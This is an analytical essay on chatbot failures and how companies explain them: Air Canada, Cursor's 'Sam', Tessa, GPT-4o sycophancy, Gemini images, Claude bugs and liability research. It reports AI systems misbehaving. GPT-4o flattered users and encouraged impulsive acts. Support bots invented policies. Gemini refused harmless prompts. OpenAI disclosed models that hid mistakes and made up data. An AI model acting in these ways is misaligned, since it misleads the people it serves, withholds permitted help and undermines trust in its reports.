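Somebody at xAI had once written at least some of the old instructions for Grok to follow, even if the update restored them by accident. The company called them "deprecated", which makes them sound foreign to the product, but the full set it published included an order not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and the Associated Press had found the same sentence in the live prompt in May. xAI blamed the behaviour on the update alone and did not discuss the changes made over the holiday weekend. After the posts, though,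 it deleted the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, according to The Decoder, while Grok 4's prompt contained a similar one. The deletion suggests that somebody at the company thought the line had contributed to the behaviour.

xAI also described the tests that Grok normally undergoes before a release, including attempts to provoke the complete bot into misbehaving. It did not say whether the update of July 7 had gone through them. If it had, the tests were too weak to catch a failure that users found within hours. If it had not, anyone who could change the code around Grok could change its behaviour without a test, and this would remain true after xAI deleted the old instructions.

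### The chatbot as culprit

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the discount and did not get it. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

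When Moffatt brought a claim before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the airline instead argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That wording is his paraphrase, though it is often quoted as Air Canada's own. He called the suggestion "a remarkable submission" and noted that Air Canada had not explained it. An employee represented the airline, and the case was decided on written submissions, so the argument may never have been considered company policy.

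Air Canada also blamed the customer, arguing that they had not followed the proper procedure and could have read the linked page. Rivers rejected both defences. He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

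No employee gave Moffatt the wrong advice, and the correct rule was one click away, but blaming the chatbot does not explain why its answer was wrong. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the answer as an AI's invention, which the decision does not establish. If the chatbot worked from a script, an employee may have typed in a wrong or outdated rule. The airline would then have needed to correct the text, whereas a chatbot that makes up answers needs tighter limits on what it can say. Rivers did not have to know which it was, because the duty of care covers both, but anyone trying to prevent another wrong answer would need to know.

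In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a programming assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. Some wrote to customer support and received an answer from "Sam", a bot, which eWeek quotes as saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The bot had invented this policy, and customers began to cancel. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", according to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025). Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that he also named a fault in how the software managed logins.

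Truell did not suggest that the bot was responsible for its own answer. He also named two faults, and customers could test what he said about the policy by logging in on a second machine. The two faults probably combined to produce the false policy. Support documents don't cover a bug that nobody has noticed, so a bot that has to answer anyway must make something up, and a one-device policy would explain the symptoms. People who write to support during a new failure are therefore the most likely to get an invented answer.

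Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote that Cursor's leaders could have avoided the mess by understanding that AI makes mistakes and cannot take responsibility for them. She also criticised the company for not telling customers that Sam was a bot. That was a separate choice, and it probably made the error more harmful, because people have more reason to doubt a policy announced by a machine than by a member of staff. In his apology for the wrong answer, Truell did not explain why the bot had a person's name or why it could state company policy without anybody checking.

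### Tessa and its supplier

Tessa, a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders, gave dieting advice to people who had them. Researchers at Washington University and Stanford designed it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which offered it on its website. Cass, a mental-health chatbot company, operated it for free. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned.

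NEDA initially dismissed the complaint and later deleted its statement (*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*, 2023). It took its chatbot, Tessa, offline on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots. Less than a week earlier, NEDA had announced plans to replace its human helpline staff with Tessa (Morris, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*, 2023).

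NEDA then blamed Cass. Both organisations agree that Tessa was supposed to choose from answers that experts had written in advance, and that in 2022 Cass gave it a generative AI question-and-answer feature that could compose its own answers. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. But Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said that the change was part of NEDA's contract.

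Both accounts could be right if the contract allowed upgrades and nobody told NEDA about this one. The contract would show what Cass was entitled to do, and the correspondence between the two organisations would show what NEDA knew. Outsiders can't check either account without those documents.

The upgrade is a plausible cause because it undid the main safety measure. Futurism reports that the researchers had deliberately limited Tessa to prewritten answers, and that a six-month clinical trial had tested that version before NEDA put it online in February 2022. The trial had not tested the version people used after Cass added the new feature.

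An earlier complaint suggests that generative AI may not have been the only source of Tessa's harmful advice. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. NEDA passed them on, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says the advice came from Tessa's prewritten text, not generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, says her team did not write it. Both disown the wording, but if Rauws is right, somebody put it in the script, and removing the generative feature would not have been enough to stop Tessa from giving harmful advice.

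*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* questions whether Tessa was ever purely scripted, because its makers had also described a proprietary AI algorithm that allowed "nuanced responses". In the article's example, Tessa replied "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" to a user who had said they hated their appearance and had no friends.

Rauws also says NEDA reported a problem with the new feature early in 2023. Thompson says she does not know which event he means. Even if he is right, NEDA may have reported a bad answer without realising that generative AI had produced it. But the October complaint alone gave NEDA a reason to test Tessa before recommending it to people who had relied on the helpline. Such a test would not have required access to Cass's software or a copy of the contract, since Maxwell needed only a single conversation.

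Cass controlled the software and NEDA chose to offer it to vulnerable people, so each could have prevented the harm. Rauws told the Wall Street Journal that Tessa had "performed really well" in most cases and had advised users to consult their healthcare provider. Performance in most cases is a poor measure of a service in which, as Thompson told the same newspaper, "every word counts". She also said that NEDA was not giving up on technology and would probably offer a chatbot again. A new supplier would not make the next chatbot safer unless somebody had the job of testing it after every upgrade.

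## When do companies name their own decisions?

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had made "the wrong call" when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o the week before. Some of its testers had sensed that something was off, but the company launched the update anyway. This goes further than admitting to a bug or an unapproved edit, because OpenAI was faulting a deliberate choice it had made with information it already had.

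OpenAI's statement is a post-mortem, the responsible organisation's written account of what failed, why, and what will change. Other developers can act on a post-mortem if it describes the fault precisely enough for them to check their own products for it, explains why testing missed it, and names a repair that worked. They also need some evidence that the diagnosis is right.

### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

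OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update. "Sycophancy" is the industry's word for flattery and excessive agreement. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training individually, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. The April update combined changes that were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

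A reward signal is a score for one quality of an answer, such as correctness, safety or popularity with users. OpenAI combines several such scores to decide which answers to reinforce in training, so the result depends on how much weight each score has.

Suppose a user wants to quit his job and put his savings into a friend's café. A chatbot could be candid about the risks, or it could call the plan brave. The scores below for these two answers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own, and the totals are weighted averages.

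| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total with 25% weight on thumbs-up | With 30% | With 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.650 | 0.625 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.640 |

The flattering answer ranks higher once the thumbs-up signal has more than a third of the weight. Two changes that would each raise the weight from 25% to 30% look harmless when tested separately, but together they raise it to 35% and reverse the ranking. Over many such comparisons, the model learns to flatter in general. This resembles OpenAI's "early assessment" that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

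Thumbs-up data favours flattery because people usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it. The café owner clicks the button when he feels encouraged, and is unlikely to change his rating if the café later fails. OpenAI had described this problem in a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as focusing "too much on short-term feedback".

### Why the tests did not stop the launch

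OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions staff run before release, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured flattery, although the company's rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so an update that told well-meaning users what they wanted to hear could pass all of them.

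OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A flattering model would be expected to do well in such a trial, so the result was not an independent check. OpenAI conceded only that the trial lacked "the right signals" to detect flattery.

Only the expert testers noticed a problem. They talk to each new model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call it flattery, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results, and it chose to launch the update.

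The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce this behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first post did not mention the testers or the decision to overrule them. Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read blog, called the post "relatively thin" and noted that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. He compared the longer post that followed to "a good outage postmortem". The fuller account came after public criticism, but it is unclear whether the criticism prompted it or OpenAI needed more time to investigate.

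Another developer could act on the second post by requiring every release to pass a test for flattery, no longer using thumbs-up ratings to judge a model trained on them, and letting testers delay a launch. OpenAI promised something close to the last of these when it said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even if the numbers looked good. But it didn't give test scores, reward weights or the number of users in the trial, so other companies that copy its new procedures have to trust its diagnosis.

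### Google's tuning and the wrong pictures

Google had named its own training choices a year earlier. In February 2024, three weeks after letting its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, it switched the feature off because of complaints about false depictions of historical figures. The pictures included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo (2024), and Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*).

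Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, identified two failures in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably do not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and the model had become "way more cautious than we intended", so it refused harmless prompts.

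The first failure shows that a developer who adjusts a model to produce variety should also test it on requests where the historical setting or the user's wording determines what the people should look like. Raghavan did not say whether Google had run such a test before launch, or how the tuning worked. Google might have retrained the image model or added words to users' requests before the model received them, and these would need different repairs. Raghavan's explanation of the second failure is even vaguer. He wrote that the model grew more cautious "over time", but a model does not do this unless somebody changes its training, its instructions or its filters.

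Later in the post, Raghavan wrote that hallucinations, or things a model makes up, are "a known challenge" for all language models and that sometimes "the AI just gets things wrong". This weakens his earlier explanation. The software produced a Black Viking because Google had tuned it for variety, not because of a random error, though Google did not want variety in that case. Readers who remember only the remark about hallucinations will blame the technology for Google's tuning decision.

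### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Some suspected that the company was weakening the model to save money. In its incident log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic denied ever intentionally weakening the model and thanked users for reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. On September 17 it published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

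The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It began on August 5 with about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users could get poor answers for a whole conversation while others noticed nothing.

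A wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips caused a second fault from August 25. It sometimes gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The third bug affected how the model chose its next token (a word or part of one). A language model gives every possible token a probability and chooses among the likeliest. Different steps of this calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens first, and the likeliest one was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. Its engineers removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut that saves time by finding the likeliest tokens approximately. The shortcut occasionally returned completely wrong results.

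Most of this belongs under faulty changes, but Anthropic also described choices behind the faults. It had preferred a fast approximate method to an exact one and relied on evaluations too insensitive to detect what users were noticing. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, which slowed the search for the bugs. Anthropic kept the privacy rules, switched to the exact method despite a small loss of efficiency, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public.

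The stray Thai characters support the company's denial, because a deliberate attempt to save money would be unlikely to produce them. But they don't rule out other reductions that were intentional.

Engineers running models on the same chips could use this account to look for the same numerical mismatch or scan answers for characters from the wrong alphabet. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports public responses from employees of two competitors. Clive Chan of OpenAI praised the debugging and the write-up. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble, a decision that Anthropic had explained but not reconsidered. Another engineer, Mike Hearn, objected that the test Anthropic published for the third bug only printed results for a person to read, when it should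 have run automatically and failed if the bug returned.

### Goblins and shorter answers

Two detailed post-mortems appeared within a week of each other in April 2026. One of them, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), describes how the company's models had started to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI found the cause by narrowing down where the word "goblin" appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word. The company then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. During training, "goblin" also became more common in answers written without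 the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with them. OpenAI had then used some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which reinforced the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality in March. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so staff added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, the company's coding assistant. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, so readers could see the mentions return.

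The cause is very similar to that of the flattery, where rewarding user satisfaction also favoured a side effect that nobody had asked for. This time the reward was for a playful style. Here, though, OpenAI measured each step, and another developer could repeat the method by comparing the scores of answers with and without a suspicious feature. If flattery passes into later training data as goblins did, restoring an older version of GPT-4o would not remove it from future models. OpenAI does not discuss this in its 2025 posts.

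The other post-mortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, is about a programming assistant, but it gives more detail on decisions than any of the chatbot accounts. On March 4, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The company later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on April 7, after users said they preferred the better answers.

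On March 26 Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so Claude gradually lost the record of why it was doing things. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing individual lines of the prompt, and linked the instruction to a 3% drop in one evaluation. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

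Anthropic published the harmful instruction in full, so other developers can test similar wording. The company also admitted that the deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing, and said that more of its staff would use the public version. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticized the timing, arguing that developers had needed information during the seven weeks when the tool was getting worse, because many of them blamed themselves. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, telling Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full.

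### When is it easier to be candid?

| Incident | Reported effect on users | How the company reversed it | What users could already see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Flattery, encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | Restored the previous version | The flattery |
| Gemini pictures, 2024 | False or offensive pictures, refusals | Switched off pictures of people | The pictures and refusals |
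| Claude faults, 2025 | Worse answers, stray characters | Corrected the routing and withdrew faulty code | Worse answers, but no clear pattern |
| ChatGPT goblins, 2025–26 | Odd metaphors | Removed the reward and the personality | The repeated words |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Forgetfulness, weaker programming | Reversed two changes and fixed a bug | Worse answers and the new default setting |

None of the companies' accounts named an injured person. The flattery was the most serious case, since OpenAI itself connected it with mental health and emotional dependence, but OpenAI described only kinds of harm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to identify the harms that resulted from the flattery, after the journalist Kashmir Hill wrote about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". OpenAI gave much more evidence about the goblins, which hurt nobody, than about the flattery.

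The companies could also reverse the errors, at least in the product. A company that has restored an older version can describe its mistake as finished, but it can't do that after a death. None of the accounts mentioned a lawsuit. OpenAI published its post-mortem almost four months before Adam Raine's parents sued over his death, and in court the company blamed misuse.

Users had already seen the symptoms in all five cases, so the companies would have struggled to deny them. But the companies volunteered facts that users could not have discovered themselves: the testers' unease, the deleted workaround and the goblin reward. In September 2026 OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a framework for disclosing worrying behaviour by its models, with six reports from the previous six months. These include cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, according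 to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026).

A company may avoid naming its own decisions even when the harm is mild and reversal is easy. xAI stopped Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 within a day, yet it blamed only an accidental update. Five accounts that companies chose to publish cannot show which circumstance matters most, because nobody can compare them with the post-mortems that companies kept private.

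### Decisions without deciders

"We decided to launch" is more informative than "an update went wrong", but it does not identify who decided. Individual names matter little to other developers, and publishing them could make staff less willing to report mistakes. Roles matter more, so it would help to know whether OpenAI's testers could appeal to someone outside the product team, and whether the person who approved the release had read the testers' comments.

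The companies also wrote little about pressure. OpenAI did not explain why it could not delay the update a few days to ask the testers what felt wrong. All three of Anthropic's changes to Claude Code would have reduced how much computing power the product used. Anthropic said it made them because of waiting times, usage limits and wordiness. It told Fortune that it was working to get more computing capacity to users, but did not say whether a shortage had influenced the changes. It also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is compatible with lowering a default setting, even though doing so made the answers slightly worse, but customers may not see the difference.

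What a company knew before an incident is the hardest thing for outsiders to judge. Anthropic dated its first workaround, which shows that signs of trouble with dropped tokens went back eight months. OpenAI gave no date for its discussions of flattery. It said that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had been less common a year before and had not been a main focus, which may explain why it did not require a flattery test before release. But OpenAI had already written a rule against flattery, and outsiders cannot tell whether it overlooked the test or postponed it without knowing when staff first raised the risk.

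## What does each explanation cost or save the company?

A company explaining an incident has to weigh its reputation against its legal position, and the two often require different statements. OpenAI's admission that it made "the wrong call" on the flattering GPT-4o helped it look honest, but a claimant's lawyer could quote that admission in court years later.

### How explanations protect a reputation

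In the 1990s the communication scholar William Benoit catalogued how people and organisations defend themselves against accusations. His image repair theory has five groups of strategies. An accused company can deny the act or shift the blame to someone else. It can evade responsibility, for instance by calling the event an accident or saying it lacked information. It can make the act seem less offensive by playing down the harm, attacking the accuser or compensating the victims. It can promise to correct the problem. Or it can confess and ask for forgiveness, which Benoit called mortification. Companies combine these strategies freely, as Microsoft did when it first blamed users for Tay and then apologised. xAI attacked the accuser with its automatic reply to reporters, "Legacy Media Lies".

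Another communication scholar, W. Timothy Coombs, tried to predict which strategy works when. His situational crisis communication theory builds on attribution research like Weiner's. It holds that the more responsible people think an organisation is for a crisis, the more its reputation suffers and the more it has to concede. Coombs sorts crises into three clusters. People hold the organisation barely responsible for victim crises, such as rumours and sabotage by outsiders, somewhat responsible for accidents, such as technical failures, and strongly responsible for preventable crises, where somebody made a mistake, broke a rule or knowingly took a risk.

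In every crisis cluster, Coombs advises organisations to begin by telling people how to protect themselves and showing concern for those affected. After that, he recommends denial, including scapegoating, mainly against false rumours and unjustified accusations. For an accident at an organisation with a clean history, an excuse is usually enough, such as saying that it meant no harm or had little control over events. He reserves apology and compensation for preventable crises, and for accidents at organisations with a history of similar ones or a bad reputation.

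Under the theory, companies have a reason to argue over which cluster an incident belongs to. Calling it a "coordinated attack" makes the company a victim, calling it a bug makes it an accident, and saying that the release went ahead despite testers' doubts makes it preventable. All three descriptions can fit a single chatbot incident, but a company's earlier explanations limit which one it can use. When xAI blamed an unauthorised edit in May 2025, it had already blamed one in February, so it could not plausibly present the second as an isolated event.

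Another weakness of scapegoating is that it works only while people believe the scapegoat was in control. If evidence later shows otherwise, the company has to answer for both the harm and the false accusation. Something similar happened to the eating-disorder charity NEDA, which dismissed a complaint about its chatbot Tessa and then had to delete its own statement.

Experiments support parts of Coombs's theory. In *Restoring Reputations in Times of Crisis*, Claeys, Cauberghe and Vyncke (2010) showed participants different kinds of crisis and response. Preventable crises damaged reputations the most and responses such as apology repaired them the most, but matching the response to the kind of crisis made no significant difference. If that holds for chatbot incidents, a company gains less than Coombs suggests from choosing a milder response for a milder crisis.

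Research on AI failures points to a different temptation, which is to blame the machine. Nguyen and colleagues review an experiment with stories based on publicised AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, participants judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. However, in a study by Lima and colleagues that they also review, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more.

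### How fault becomes money

In American courts, a victim's share of the fault can reduce the compensation a company owes, under rules that differ from state to state. Comparative negligence only reduces a partly blameworthy victim's compensation, while contributory negligence removes it. Many states have compromised by removing compensation only when the victim's fault reaches a threshold, often 50%. With that threshold, a victim found 49% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $51,000, but a victim found 50% at fault recovers nothing. A company that blames the user can therefore sometimes avoid paying any compensation by persuading a jury to assign the user one more percentage point of fault.

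Other rules determine how several defendants split the damages. Under proportionate liability, each pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one of them, so a company that is 1% at fault may have to pay the share of a user who has no money. Blaming the user under this rule saves the company much less, unless the user is also the victim.

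According to research by Hans, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also more suspicious of the people who had been injured. It is therefore unclear how jurors respond to a company that blames an injured person.

The misuse defence can defeat a claim completely. Under California's standard jury instructions, it does so only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages as part of the victim's share of fault. This explains why OpenAI's lawyers included the word "unforeseeable" in their answer to the Raines' lawsuit.

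The defence also makes careful preparation risky. A developer that tests how people might abuse its chatbot and records the results creates evidence that it foresaw the abuse. A developer that doesn't test can still be liable, because the legal standard includes what a reasonable company would have foreseen. But a company with no records can dispute what was foreseeable, while one with a detailed risk assessment has to explain why it did not act on it.

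Warnings and disclaimers offer only partial protection. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, compares them to a carmaker's announcement that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers should not rely on them. He argues that because chatbots answer in fluent ordinary language, companies can foresee that people will ask them medical and legal questions and act on the answers. He proposes making a provider liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable. He is arguing for what courts and legislators should do, although he finds support in the Canadian ruling against Air Canada.

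### When jurors blame the machine

A company that blames its model is blaming something that cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues designed their mock-juror experiment to find out who the blame then shifts to. Each participant judged two of four fictional accidents: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with earlier kidney problems, a manuscript that leaked after an editor used an AI system on it, and business files that an AI system deleted.

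In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the third, participants learned some of the legal rules described above and divided the fault again, while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

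More than a third of participants blamed the AI at least once in the first phase, and participants assigned it some fault in 97 of the 389 usable allocations. They did so much more often in the manuscript and deleted-files cases (40% and 37% of allocations), where the researchers had written the deployer as one of the causes, than in the other two cases (16% and 10%). One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting files without asking and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

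The researchers use the term "blame leakage" for blame that moves from the AI to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. They measure it in two ways, each based on a different view of where the blame should have gone. For the absolute measure, they assume that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share. For the proportional measure, they assume only that the other parties' shares should keep their original ratio, so they divide each share by the total that did not go to the AI.

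Suppose a juror first assigns 30% of the fault to the deployer, 20% to the user, 10% to the victim and 40% to the AI. Without the AI, the remaining shares total 60%, so the deployer's proportional share is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. Suppose the juror instead chooses 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 25% for the victim. The last two columns show how much of a $100,000 loss the victim could collect from the deployer if the state also uses comparative negligence.

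| Allocation (constructed example) | Deployer | User | Victim | AI | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's first answer | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% | – | – |
| Deployer takes the AI's whole share | 70% | 20% | 10% | – | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| Original ratio kept | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | – | $50,000 | $83,300 |
| Juror's second answer | 40% | 35% | 25% | – | $40,000 | $75,000 |

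On the absolute measure, 30 of the AI's 40 points have leaked, half to the user and half to the victim. On the proportional measure, the deployer is 10 points below its proportional share, the victim is 8.3 above and the user is 1.7 above. The researchers ignore deviations of up to a tenth of the AI's original share, here four points, so they would count only the victim's excess as leakage. If the user has no money, the victim collects $40,000 under proportionate liability, compared with $70,000 if the deployer had taken over the AI's share.

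In the experiment, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 allocations (73%) on the absolute measure. It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. On the proportional measure, which excludes two allocations that had given the AI all the blame, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The gap is large because anyone who keeps the original ratio counts as leaking on the absolute measure. The proportional figure is therefore better evidence that people actively shift blame towards the user or victim, though the absolute figure matters to a victim who believes that the company should answer for its AI.

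The absolute measure is also hard to apply to the kidnapping and diet cases, where the researchers gave the deployer no causal role. About a quarter of the allocations that blamed the AI came from those two cases, and a juror who moved blame to the user there may have been right. The study also does not show how much a company gains by saying "the AI made a mistake", because the scenarios did not vary what the company said and the participants did not deliberate together as a real jury does.

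Still, the result resembles a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in highly automated systems, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

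A chatbot's user is in a similar position, as the last human to act before the harmful answer. But a person chatting at home usually lacks a pilot's training, instruments and duty to supervise the machine. Leakage to the victim goes further than Elish's idea, since the victim of the leaked manuscript, for example, never operated the AI system.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would let victims collect the user's share from the company. In the constructed example, the amount the victim can collect from the deployer rises from $40,000 to $75,000, but the rule cannot recover the amount lost because 15 points of blame shifted to the victim. The researchers acknowledge this limit and note that the rule could burden smaller companies.

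The third phase offers some reassurance that jurors rarely invent a little fault for a rich company to make sure the victim gets paid. After learning a rule with a threshold, participants crossed that threshold in 10 of 258 allocations, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned only rules without one. Pooling the groups, the researchers estimated a shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6. The few who crossed did not mention money in their explanations. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold, by assuming that the company had assured the user the data would be safe, which was not in the scenario.

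### Blaming an employee or a supplier

If courts treated a chatbot like an employee, a company could not reduce its liability by blaming the chatbot. American employers are generally liable for the fault of employees acting within their jobs, and the employee's share of fault is added to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

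Blaming a human employee usually saves a company little in court, whatever it does for the company's reputation. The exception is when the employee acted outside the job. Words such as "rogue" and "unauthorised" suggest that exception, but breaking a rule while doing one's normal work is often not enough.

A deployer has more to gain from blaming its supplier. The two companies can agree in their contract who pays if the system fails, so their dispute may never reach a jury. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions. Such a rule gives each company a reason to document the other's mistakes.

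### Is a chatbot a product, a service or a speaker?

Before a court divides fault, it has to decide what kind of law applies. Product liability can make a company pay for a defective design without proof that it was careless, but American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. The First Amendment to the US Constitution also protects speech. A company is therefore better off against a claimant if the court traces the harm to what the chatbot said rather than to how the company built the app.

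Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, tested this distinction. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mainly with chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that the company had designed the characters to pass for people. The 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida) lists features she named, including written stutters, dots that imitate typing, and characters that insist they are real.

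On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app and not ideas expressed in it. She also held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they were in a position to control. But MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because she did not find their alleged conduct outrageous enough.

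Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". However, she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that by relying on users' rights, the defendants avoided saying who had created the words. That could help them deny being the publisher in other cases, such as defamation suits.

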